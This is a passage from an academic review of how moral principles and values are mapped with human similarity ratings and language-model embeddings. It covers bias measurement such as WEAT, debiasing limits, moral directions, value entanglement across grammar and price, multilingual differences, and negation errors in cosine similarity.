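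The axes of such a map have no meaning until a researcher interprets them. Peterson interpreted his axes as roughly freedom, uncertainty and time. In a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Shea (2019) thought this interpretation might be plausible but wanted more argument for it, since the relations between the principles depend on what the axes represent.

A map also requires similarity to behave like distance. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that human judgments of similarity do not. For example, distance is symmetrical, but someone might readily say that padding an expense claim is like theft and hesitate to say that theft is like padding an expense claim. A survey that presents each pair only once cannot detect this difference. Peterson grants that using straight-line distance is an assumption, though he thinks he can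 defend it for his cases.

### Ten cases, 45 pairs and 392 students

Only 30 to 52 students rated each pair of cases in Peterson's survey. In *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, Verheyen and Peterson (2020) had 475 engineering students at Texas A&M University each rate all 45 pairs of ten cases. The researchers excluded 83 students who failed an attention check, did not understand the instructions or admitted to making too little effort, leaving 392.

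Each of the five principles had two cases of 100 to 200 words. The students rated how similar two cases were "from a moral point of view" on a seven-point scale, and were told to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities. They also chose which principle, if any, should apply to each case. The 173 students in Survey A chose principles first, while the 219 in Survey B rated similarity before they had seen the principles.

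Verheyen and Peterson averaged the ratings and compared the stress of the resulting maps with that of 10,000 maps made from random numbers. They set the cutoff three standard deviations below the random maps' average stress.

| Stress-1 | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Survey A | 0.155 | 0.088 |
| Survey B | 0.167 | 0.088 |
| Random data, average | 0.235 | 0.140 |
| Cutoff | 0.174 | 0.092 |

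All four maps pass, though the three-dimensional ones barely do. They also pass a second test, which shuffles the real ratings among the pairs. Shuffled ratings fit as well as the real ones less than once in a thousand times.

In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle were close together. For example, Chinese internet censorship was near a Texas law that stopped the city of Denton from banning fracking. This happened in Survey B too, so the students were not just repeating a sorting they had already done. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases were not clearly separated, and Verheyen and Peterson acknowledge that one could take this as a reason to have four principles instead of five.

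The map becomes much less informative when each principle has only one case. There are 32 ways to choose one case per principle, and most of the resulting sets of five failed the shuffling test. Verheyen and Peterson conclude that the structure is "mostly local", meaning it comes mainly from the closeness of the two cases within each pair. They do find some order in the longer distances, since a map based only on how often students gave two cases the same principle looked much like the map based on similarity. Still, the ratings support claims that two cases are alike far better than claims such as "fairness is closer to autonomy than to sustainability". Anyone using such a map to show that two principles or theories are neighbours needs the second kind of claim.

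### "Similar with respect to what?"

Before this study appeared, two reviewers of Peterson's *The Ethics of Technology* had questioned whether the ratings meant anything. Shrader-Frechette (2017) argued that asking how morally similar two cases are is incoherent unless the question specifies a respect. If one person compares the cases for catastrophic consequences and another for fairness, they are using the label "moral similarity" for different concepts, and averaging their ratings makes no more sense than averaging one person's height with another's weight. Lokhorst (2018) raised the same problem and listed over a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, as further respects in which cases might be similar. Lokhorst also asked why there should be five principles, since four or six would divide the space just as well.

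Peterson replied that his critics did not know the technique. Researchers use multidimensional scaling when they do not want to name the dimensions in advance, and they look for them in the finished map. That seems a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, since people can say how alike two colours are without first hearing about hue and lightness. But the colour map works because most people see colours in much the same way, and the critics doubted that people see moral cases in much the same way.

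Verheyen and Peterson cite the reliability of the ratings as evidence of a shared structure. They split the participants into two halves, averaged each half's ratings and measured how well the averages agreed. After a standard correction for the size of the halves, the reliability was 0.99 in both surveys. Yet the correlation between two students' ratings averaged only 0.29 in Survey A and 0.23 in Survey B.

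These figures are compatible because averaging cancels individual differences. If r is the average correlation between two raters and n is the number of raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the approximate reliability R of their average:

R = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

With n = 173 and r = 0.29, R is 0.99. A correlation of just 0.05 would still give 0.90. If half the students had rated every pair for consequences and the other half for fairness, with a correlation of 0.5 between two students in the same half and 0 between students in different halves, the average correlation would be about 0.25. That is close to what Verheyen and Peterson observed, and the reliability would be 0.98. Shrader-Frechette described exactly this situation, and the reliability figure cannot rule it out. A figure of 0.99 does show that the answers were not random and that another large group of similar students would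 produce nearly the same average.

A second analysis, individual differences scaling (INDSCAL), tests the objection more directly. It starts from one map for the whole group and gives each person a weight for each dimension, which stretches or shrinks the map to fit that person's ratings. If half the students had cared only about fairness, we would expect many weights near zero on the other dimensions. The lowest weight in two dimensions was 0.82 in Survey A and 0.88 in Survey B, so no one seems to have ignored a dimension. This is the best evidence against the critics, but the weights can only adjust dimensions that the group map already contains. If a few students compared the cases in some other respect, the map would fit their ratings poorly.

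The group map fitted some students' similarity ratings badly. The fit was worse the more often a student chose a different principle from the one the researchers had intended for a case, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. Only 9 percent of students matched the intended principle for all ten cases, and agreement on principles was about halfway between chance and perfect. So people who think different principles are relevant also tend to see different similarities between cases, much as Shrader-Frechette suspected, although the differences are not large enough to destroy the common pattern. Finding that pattern reliably takes a larger group, since in random samples of 20 students, between 30 and 50 percent of the maps failed at least one of the two tests.

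The choice of cases can also affect what people base their comparisons on. In *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, examples of wrongdoing grouped by how immoral people found them rather than by the kind of wrong, whereas examples of good conduct fell into three clusters. Shrader-Frechette made a related complaint that Peterson's case descriptions had so little detail that they made the answer obvious. His case about greenhouse gases left out who caused the emissions and who would suffer from them, so it was no surprise that most people chose sustainability over fairness.

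The later study's materials have the same weakness. Verheyen and Peterson deliberately gave the two cases for each principle different subjects, but the fracking case ends with the question of whether it was right to restrict property owners' "independence, self-governance and freedom", which is almost word for word what the autonomy principle protects. The censorship case also includes a question about limits on "freedom". Students could have matched the two cases by their wording, without any deeper moral comparison. Shared vocabulary can therefore be a problem for human ratings as well as for embeddings.

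### One map, two sets of weights

People who agree on where the cases are on a map may still disagree about which principle applies. Suppose the first dimension is how much a measure restricts freedom and the second is how uncertain its effects are. The paradigm case for cost-benefit is at (0, 0) and the one for autonomy is at (3, 3). A proposed law would require devices that stop cars from exceeding the speed limit. It restricts drivers quite a lot and its effects are fairly well known, so it is at (2, 0.5).

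The distances from the law to the two paradigm cases are:

- to cost-benefit: √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06
- to autonomy: √(1² + 2.5²) = 2.69

The law falls under the cost-benefit principle. If it saves enough lives for the money, and no alternative does better, it passes.

Now take someone who gives freedom double weight. This doubles every difference along the first dimension:

- to cost-benefit: √(4² + 0.5²) = 4.03
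- to autonomy: √(2² + 2.5²) = 3.20

The law now falls under the autonomy principle and fails, because it reduces drivers' freedom. The switch happens when the weight on freedom passes √2 (about 1.41). The two people agree on both paradigm cases, on how restrictive the law is, and on how certain its effects are. They disagree about how much freedom matters, and they cannot learn that from the map. Averaging over many people would produce one set of weights and hence one verdict, but the person in the minority would have no reason to think the average was right about freedom.

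Peterson and Verheyen say they study the opinions people hold and do not derive an "ought" from an "is". Getting advice from the map requires the added premise that people's similarity judgments are reasonably accurate on average. This premise is moral, and a strict Kantian who thinks most people are too lenient about lying would reject it.

### When two principles claim the same case

The regions also presuppose that different moral principles apply to different cases, a point on which the major theories disagree. Mill and Kant each thought a single principle covered every case. A utilitarian would apply something like the cost-benefit principle to all ten cases in the survey, but the tessellation confines that principle to one of five regions. Verheyen and Peterson defend this by arguing that no single principle could explain the ratings. They say that people who judged by Kant's categorical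 imperative alone would rate all the cases that satisfy it as fully alike and as maximally different from all others, and the students' ratings were not so polarised. But this argument overlooks that someone can think two acts are wrong for the same ultimate reason and still notice that one is much worse, or that one works through deception and the other through force.

Someone who accepts the five principles still needs a way to handle conflicts between them. The simplest version of Peterson's method applies the principle with the nearest paradigm case and ignores the others, however close they come. One of the survey's cost-benefit cases is about whether it would be right to spend tax money on reducing carbon dioxide emissions if this cost much more than the damage it prevented. In Survey A, 46 percent of students applied the cost-benefit principle, which forbids the spending, and 33 percent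 applied the sustainability principle, which does not forbid it. The case is placed in the cost-benefit region because it resembles other cost-benefit cases more than it resembles sustainability cases, but that resemblance is no reason to ignore the depletion of resources.

Peterson's remedy is to let a principle have several paradigm cases. Each choice of paradigm cases divides the space differently, so the principles' regions overlap. He holds that an act in an overlap is right to some degree and wrong to some degree. He has since written a book on degrees of right and wrong, *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023). Verheyen and Peterson suggest measuring how far a principle applies to a case by the share of divisions that place the case in that principle's region. But that share depends on how many paradigm cases the researchers chose and where those cases lie. If the carbon case fell under cost-benefit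 in three divisions out of four, it would not follow that costs mattered three times as much as sustainability.

Even if rightness comes in degrees, a government must still choose a level of spending. Shrader-Frechette reports that the book allows an agent in this position to choose at random among the conflicting options, provided each principle is given due weight. She objects that this dismisses moral conflicts instead of assessing them, as a method for practical ethics should, and that it makes both halting and not halting climate change "somewhat wrong" merely because people appeal to different principles.

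Ross would have told the government to judge which duty was weightier in the circumstances. Verheyen and Peterson concede that their account does not capture this balancing and say that similarity ratings describe the outcome once people have done it. Shea found that weighing also reappeared in Peterson's book when it discussed actual cases, as disputes over which paradigm case was most similar or what a word in a principle meant. A student who puts the carbon case near the other cost-benefit case may already have decided that the money matters more, in which case the distance between the cases on the map reflects that decision.

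## Checking the space for bias learned from text

The students in Verheyen and Peterson's survey could draw on their knowledge of governments and property as well as the wording of the cases, whereas an embedding model learns only from text. The model places two moral terms close together if writers use them in similar contexts, which may happen because the terms appear in the same arguments, because writers praise both, or because of one culture's habits. Researchers first studied bias learned from text using stereotypes about gender and race, which are easier to recognise than a slant in moral vocabulary.

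### How associations enter an embedding

Early embeddings gave each word a single list of numbers. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) examined GloVe, an embedding trained on about 840 billion words of web text. GloVe's training makes the similarity between two words' lists depend on how likely the words are to occur near each other.

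Embeddings also pick up indirect associations, which run through other words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", since writers often leave out what readers will assume. A simple count would suggest that "nurse" is a male word, but it is closer to "female" in the embedding because of these indirect associations.

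Training embeddings on text captures facts, harmless preferences and prejudices through the same process. In GloVe, the gender associations of 50 occupations had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call all such regularities biases and only the harmful ones prejudices. They argue that no algorithm can identify the prejudices by itself, because whether a regularity is harmful depends on its effect on a society.

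### The Word Embedding Association Test

To measure these associations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues devised the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which appeared in *Science* in 2017. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people can pair one group of words with another, and used cosines in place of reaction times. The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w with the attributes is

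s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(**w**, **a**) over A − mean of cos(**w**, **b**) over B

The effect size is the gap between the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the associations of all the target words:

d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] / SD of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

Suppose we want to test whether a space presents Kantian vocabulary more favourably than utilitarian vocabulary. Let X be "dignity" and "duty", let Y be "utility" and "efficiency", and let A and B be lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. In this invented example, "dignity" has an average cosine of 0.45 with the pleasant words and 0.15 with the unpleasant ones, so its association is the difference, 0.30. The associations of "duty", "utility" and "efficiency" are 0.20, 0.10 and 0. The mean is 0.25 for X and 0.05 for Y, and the standard deviation of all four associations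 is 0.112, so d is 0.20 / 0.112, or 1.79, out of a maximum of 2.

A permutation test checks how often a random division of the same words would produce a gap at least as large. There are six ways to choose two of the four words for X, and only the actual choice produces a gap that large. The p-value is therefore one in six, or 0.17, which is weak evidence despite the very large effect size. The effect size can also mislead because it doesn't depend on the scale of the associations. If all four were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.79, although the differences in cosine would be too small to matter.

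Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took longer word lists from earlier psychological studies. The names of 25 flowers were closer to pleasant words than the names of 25 insects were, with an effect size of 1.50 and a p-value below one in ten million. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (effect size 1.41). Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (effect size 1.81).

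Later work has made researchers more careful with these numbers. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect size may be an artifact of how the vectors happen to lie in the space, so the permutation test is needed. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had already noted that the "subjects" in the test are words, not people. A low p-value means the pattern holds across the chosen words, but it doesn't measure how much the writers differed. If most writers used "duty" approvingly and a minority used it scornfully, the embedding would still contain one vector for "duty".

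### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to repair an embedding that had learned from Google News. It completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found a single direction that accounted for most of the variation among the differences. Call it **g**, with length 1. From every word that should be neutral they removed the part that lay along **g**, then restored the vector to length 1:

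**w**′ = (**w** − (**w** · **g**) **g**) / |**w** − (**w** · **g**) **g**|

They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both. Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the embedding's top 150 analogies to be stereotyped before the changes and 6 percent afterwards. Scores on standard tests of word similarity barely changed.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that much of the bias remained after the repair. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and used a clustering program to divide their repaired vectors into two groups, without giving it any information about gender. The groups matched the words' original bias in 92.5 percent of cases, down from 99.9 percent before the repair. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 repaired words, and it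 predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was 96.5 percent on a rival embedding that Zhao and colleagues had trained from scratch to be gender-neutral. In the repaired embedding, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near words such as "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

The arithmetic of the dot product explains why. For two words of length 1,

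**w** · **v** = (**w** · **g**)(**v** · **g**) + **w**⊥ · **v**⊥

where **w**⊥ and **v**⊥ are the parts of the words at right angles to **g**. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that occupation words had an average cosine of only 0.08 with the gender direction, ignoring the sign. Two such words owe at most 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, of their cosine to **g**. Removing **g** therefore leaves their similarity almost untouched, even if they became similar in the first place because writers associated both with women.

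Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. A developer trying to remove bias from a value space could therefore find a direction for general approval, delete it, and truthfully report that no moral term has a component along it. But terms that writers praise might still cluster together.

### The search for a moral direction

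If an embedding contains stereotypes, it might also contain moral norms. Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, began with about 20,000 verbs and used the WEAT association score to pick the 50 closest to positive words ("Dos") and the 50 closest to negative ones ("Don'ts"). They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I murder?", and computed

bias = cos(answer "yes", question) − cos(answer "no", question)

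The verb's moral score is the average over the ten questions. Across the 100 verbs, this score had a correlation of 0.73 with the WEAT score.

This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because both scores come from embeddings, although from different models. The verbs also came from the two extremes of a list, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The positive and negative word lists were not specifically moral either. The Dos include "brunch", "picnic" and "sightsee", and the Don'ts include "miscount" and "suppurate". "Rot" scored −0.55, slightly worse than "murder" at −0.52, which suggests that the scale measures unpleasantness at least as much as wrongness.

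Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, compared a better version with human answers. They used BERT, an early language model, to embed questions about selected positive, neutral and negative verbs, then took the direction along which the embeddings varied most. This "moral direction" accounted for about 26 percent of the variation. Scores along it correlated 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and 0.79 with those of 234 people online. The scores also reflected some context, with "killing people" at −1.0 and "killing time" at 0.4.

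The result depended heavily on the choice of verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues used random verbs instead, the main direction explained about 15 percent of the variation, and its correlation with human answers was moderate or absent, depending on the verbs. To get a moral axis as the main direction, the researchers had to start with verbs that they already knew to be good, bad or neutral. Even then, some results were odd. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, close to "eating humans" at −0.7, although the students were evenly split on eating meat and most of the online participants approved of it.

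The human answers also reflect more than moral judgment. Participants answered questions that began "Should I", and nearly all of them said yes to having savings, which is prudent but hardly a duty. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, illustrate the ambiguity with the question "should I do my homework?". The answer may depend on the speaker's desires, their goals or the rules, and only the last reading raises an ethical question.

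Talat and colleagues criticised Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues had trained on people's judgments of everyday situations, but several of their points also apply to the moral direction. Delphi's examples included "it is bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to it" and "Mormons should not drink coffee", so medical advice and religious rules counted as morality. Talat and colleagues also argue that an average of many people's judgments cannot replace an ethical system, because people develop ethics by arguing and dissenting from accepted norms. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports a related criticism of training methods that are meant to be ethical but are not explicit about which values they encode, and so mix conflicting views.

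Their third objection is that a system that issues moral verdicts prescribes behaviour, even if its builders call it descriptive. Schramowski and colleagues say that language models cannot show what is actually right and should not give moral advice. Yet they also used the moral direction to filter the output of GPT-2, another early model, by blocking words that would push a sentence's score too low. On prompts that invited toxic text, the strictest setting reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 71 to 29 percent. Few people would object to that result, but the same scores would also produce a filter that treats eating meat almost like cannibalism, which would be harder to defend.

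Both teams relate their work to deontological ethics because they score acts rather than consequences. But one number per act can record at most a verdict, not the reason for it. A low score for "lying" would fit Mill's theory, or a simple dislike of liars, as well as it fits Kant's theory.

### Moral value mixed with grammar and price

If general approval affects a moral score, moral value should also affect scores for judgments that have nothing to do with morality, and other kinds of value should affect moral scores. *Value as Semantic Embedding*, an early test of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 embeddings, found that moral value and personal benefit were deeply entangled. "Winning the lottery" received a high moral value, and "losing my wallet" received a low one.

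Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested the problem with sentences in which different kinds of value vary independently. They described 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for a total of 68 sentences. A second set of 68 used the same actions but added an irrelevant object at four price levels. For example, someone donating a kidney notices either a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on the nurse's wrist. About 41 people rated each sentence in the first set for morality, and another group of the same size rated it for grammar. The correlation between the moral and grammar ratings was 0.05, so people kept the two separate. The correlation between the moral ratings and the objects' retail prices was also 0.05.

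The researchers then had more than thirty language models rate the sentences. The moral ratings from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a correlation of 0.46 with its grammar ratings and 0.73 with its price ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77, though the sentence has no errors. The table shows how closely several models' grammar and price ratings followed both the quality they were supposed to measure and human moral ratings.

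| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with human moral ratings | Price ratings: with retail price (log) | Price ratings: with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
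| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The closed models, whose weights are not public, did not show the grammar effect. The large closed models did not show the price effect either, but smaller ones such as GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did. The number of parameters did not predict the effect across models. The leak ran mostly in one direction, since grammatical errors hardly affected the models' ratings of morality. Those ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher for every model in the table.

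Moral and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5 7B still had a correlation of 0.40 when Cho and colleagues selected sentences that were equally predictable to the model at each level of grammar. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences are both rare in text and models give lower ratings to anything unusual. They suspect that it arises partly because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and purchases. Models trained only on raw text showed the overlap too, so later training on human preferences cannot be the sole cause.

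The overlap also appeared in the models' activations. Cho and colleagues computed a morality direction by subtracting the average activation for 48 descriptions of bad acts from the average for 48 descriptions of good ones, and computed directions for grammar and price in a similar way. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the morality and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. For morality and price, the correlation was 0.37 in layer 9 and −0.80 in layer 17, so whether the model appears to link goodness with high prices or low ones depends on which layer is examined.

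To see whether the overlap caused the faulty ratings, the researchers intervened on the morality direction **m** while the model was working. Ordinary ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. It gave unreliable results in their checks, so they subtracted that part twice, which reverses it:

**x**′ = **x** − 2(**x** · **m**) **m**

Making this change at the best layer raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved when the researchers intervened in the middle layers. This is good evidence that moral information had been interfering with the other judgments. But the same intervention lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. A shared value space needs its moral information, so its builders cannot use this intervention to fix it.

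Cho and colleagues also report significant entanglement in embedding models from the GPT and Gemini families, which are closer to the models people use to build value spaces. The published evaluation of HiVES includes no such test.

### What changes with the language

An embedding may also reflect the culture that produced most of its training text. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, computed the moral direction in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese, using the multilingual model XLM-R and a separate model for each language. They first had to train the models to produce sentence embeddings, because averaging the word-level embeddings often gave near-random scores. After that training, the scores correlated at 0.74 to 0.86 with the human answers that Schramowski and colleagues had collected. None of those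 answers came specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers, so these correlations do not show that the Arabic scores match Arabic speakers' moral views.

German and English scores had a correlation of 0.95 inside the multilingual model but 0.89 when they came from separate models. Hämmerl and colleagues think English may be influencing the German scores. For Czech and Arabic, the correlation was lower in the multilingual model (0.78) than in the separate ones (0.89). These two languages had the least training text in XLM-R, so the gap may reflect the data more than Czech and Arabic morals. The researchers also scored a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory, and the differences between languages did not reliably match those between people in different countries. The models relied heavily on individual words and often mishandled negation, which is a serious flaw because "one must lie"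 and "one must not lie" are opposite verdicts.

Hämmerl and colleagues avoided training on pairs of translated sentences, a common way to make multilingual embeddings, because it forces translations close together and could hide differences in the original model. An existing model trained on such pairs showed much higher correlations between languages. Agreement across languages in such a model may therefore come from the training, just as agreement across theories may come from shared anchors.

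A larger study of newer models, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), tested 13 open-weight models on moral questions in six languages. The models' verdicts differed substantially between languages, while their reasoning was much more alike and only partly matched the norms of the communities concerned. The same caution applies to UniVaR, the value embedding that Kim and colleagues used as a baseline. If a model's position in UniVaR shifts with the language of the question, we know that its answers changed, but we need data from speakers of that language to tell whether the change reflects their values.

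### Approval, topic and culture as causes of closeness

Two terms from different theories may therefore be neighbours for reasons unrelated to agreement. For example, people praise both Ross's "beneficence" and the moral foundation of care. The two also appear in the same stories about helping, and English-speaking writers may pair them more readily than other writers do.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure of indirect bias gives a rough way to estimate the part played by approval. They devised it for gender, to explain why "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and attributed 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. With an approval direction in place of the gender direction, the share of the similarity between **w** and **v** that comes from approval is

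β = [ cos(**w**, **v**) − cos(**w**⊥, **v**⊥) ] / cos(**w**, **v**)

where **w**⊥ and **v**⊥ are now what remains of the two vectors without approval. Take a term from each of two theories, at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), with approval as the first coordinate. Their cosine is 0.36. Without approval they are at right angles and their cosine is 0, so β is 1, and approval accounts for all of the similarity. In a real space β would probably be too low, because, as Gonen and Goldberg found with gender, an association can survive in the neighbourhoods after its direction has gone.

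A defender of value embeddings can reply that these associations are also data about how people use moral words. TU Darmstadt's *Developing a moral compass from human texts* compares embeddings to a microscope for studying the moral values of text collections and how a society's values develop. Jentzsch and colleagues suggest comparing the Bible with the Pāli Canon, the Buddhist scriptures. The correlation of 0.90 with employment statistics shows that embeddings can capture facts about a society. A historian who found "duty" moving closer to "obedience" over a century would have learned something useful.

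The reply holds for claims about how people use words. If people praise beneficence and care together, a space that places them near each other is accurate about usage, but that isn't evidence that the two theories agree. A corpus also mixes its writers in proportions that nobody chose. Strict Kantians make up a tiny share of the people who write "duty" online, so the word's position mostly reflects what everyone else means by it.

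### Checks a reader can demand

The most useful check would adapt Cho and colleagues' design to ethical theories. Researchers could write sentences in which a Kantian and a utilitarian each approve and condemn the same range of acts, so that verdict, reason and topic vary independently, and ask people to confirm that these do vary independently. If two sentences are close whenever both approve, or whenever both concern lying, the space is measuring approval or topic. The sentences should include negations and vary in irrelevant features such as grammar and price.

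Anyone who reports an association test should say where the word lists came from and give the raw difference in cosines alongside the effect size. The lists need to be long enough for the permutation test to produce a small p-value. With three words in each target set, the six words can be divided in only 20 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05. Readers should ask how a claimed moral direction compares with directions built from randomly chosen words on the same human ratings.

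If the builders say they have removed a bias, they should try to recover it. They can cluster the debiased embeddings and train a classifier to predict each item's original bias, as Gonen and Goldberg did. They should also test whether removing the bias damaged the moral distinctions the space is supposed to preserve.

If a space is meant to cover several cultures, its builders should repeat the main comparisons in each language and check the results against judgments from its speakers. They should also disclose whether the embedding model was trained on translated pairs, because that training makes languages look alike even when their speakers hold different beliefs.

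## What closeness in the space does and does not show

Even if a value space passes all those checks for bias, we may still not know what its distances mean. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose embedding models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The models' cosine similarities had an average correlation of 0.87 with those ratings. The rating scale is mostly about topic, with 0 for a pair on different topics and the next step up for a pair that shares a topic and little else. A high cosine similarity is therefore good evidence that two texts are about the same subject.

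A shared subject is not enough to justify merging two values or saying that two theories agree. Two items are morally equivalent for a theory if the theory gives them the same verdict on the same ground. Equivalence is therefore transitive: if A is equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Items with opposite verdicts are not equivalent, however similar their wording, and a pair can be equivalent for Kant but not for Mill. Cosine similarity with a cut-off is not transitive, can match items with opposite verdicts because their wording is similar, and gives a pair the same result for every theory.

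### Chains of near neighbours

Put three texts on a circle of radius 1, at 0, 30 and 60 degrees:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0.87, 0.50)
- C = (0.50, 0.87)

The cosine between texts A and B is 0.87, as is the cosine between B and C, but the cosine between A and C is 0.50. A rule that treats any two texts with a cosine above 0.8 as the same equates A with B and B with C, but not A with C. A moral theory cannot sort cases this way, because if A and C each have the same verdict and ground as B, they have the same verdict and ground as each other.

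A stricter cut-off shortens each step but doesn't limit how many steps a chain can have. A cosine cut-off of 0.95 allows an angle of up to 18 degrees between neighbours, so after five steps the last vector can be at a right angle to the first, where the cosine is 0.

In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) describe building a thesaurus of 15 million Turkish terms in which chains of plausible links led from "hot" to "spicy" to "pain" to "depression". To prevent this, they let a term join a cluster only if it was a synonym of more than 51 percent of the members. Suppose B is a synonym of both A and C, but A and C are not synonyms of each other. The rule keeps C out of a cluster containing A and B, but B could equally well belong with A or with C. Tosun and colleagues break such ties by choosing the smaller cluster or, if the sizes are equal, the one with the lower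 ID number. This is harmless enough in a thesaurus, but if A and C were rival views about euthanasia, cluster size or an ID number would determine which view B was counted as supporting.

Clustering methods such as k-means avoid the inconsistency by assigning every text to exactly one cluster, which makes "in the same cluster as" transitive and gives it the logical form of an equivalence. But if the border between two clusters runs at 45 degrees on the same circle, texts at 44 and 46 degrees fall into different clusters despite a cosine above 0.999, while the text at 44 degrees shares a cluster with A, at a cosine of 0.72. The clusters also need not match anyone's verdicts.

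### Opposites that lie close together

A single negation can cause an error that a chain needs several steps to produce. Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. When people discuss whether a lie was right or wrong, they use both words in the same sentences, with the same nouns.

In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used the popular encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to compare several sentences with "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78.

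These are single examples, but larger tests give similar results. In one of Cao's tests, a model has to pick the paraphrase of a sentence from three candidates full of negations and antonyms. all-mpnet-base-v2 was right 31.3 percent of the time, slightly below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. The best model, built from a language model with seven billion parameters, scored 81.8 percent. The weakness varies a great deal between encoders, so a reader needs to know which one a value space uses.

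Part of the effect arises because reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, while paraphrasing it faithfully replaces most of the words (Frias 2026, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*). One pair, in which "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Frias then built a small set of texts in which reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original. On these, the two strongest encoders scored the paraphrase higher in 79 to 90 percent of comparisons, where chance would be 50. A few others did about as well on one of the two tasks, but in more than half of the combinations of encoder and task, the result was not clearly better than chance. Good encoders can therefore detect a reversal, but in ordinary text the shared wording can outweigh it.

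Frias's most worrying result for ethics involves changing "must" to "should". In one set of texts, every version weakened this way scored closer to the original than every faithful rewrite did. The sets were small and a single author labelled them, so the exact figure may not hold up. But "you must help" states a duty, while "you should help" gives a recommendation, and moral theories disagree about that difference. A utilitarian who holds that everyone must give away most of their income makes a much more demanding claim than someone who only thinks it would be good to.

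Developers can reduce the problem. Truong and colleagues generated negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences and retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 to move the negated ones away. The score for "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the score for the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85. The average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32 to 54, but the score for clustering fell from 44 to 37. Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that carry information about negation, but only for tasks that need it. With 1,000 training examples, this raised the eight general-purpose models' average on the paraphrase test from 59 to 75 percent. Both results suggest that a model has to ignore some differences in stance to group texts well by topic, so the person using it has to decide which matters more.

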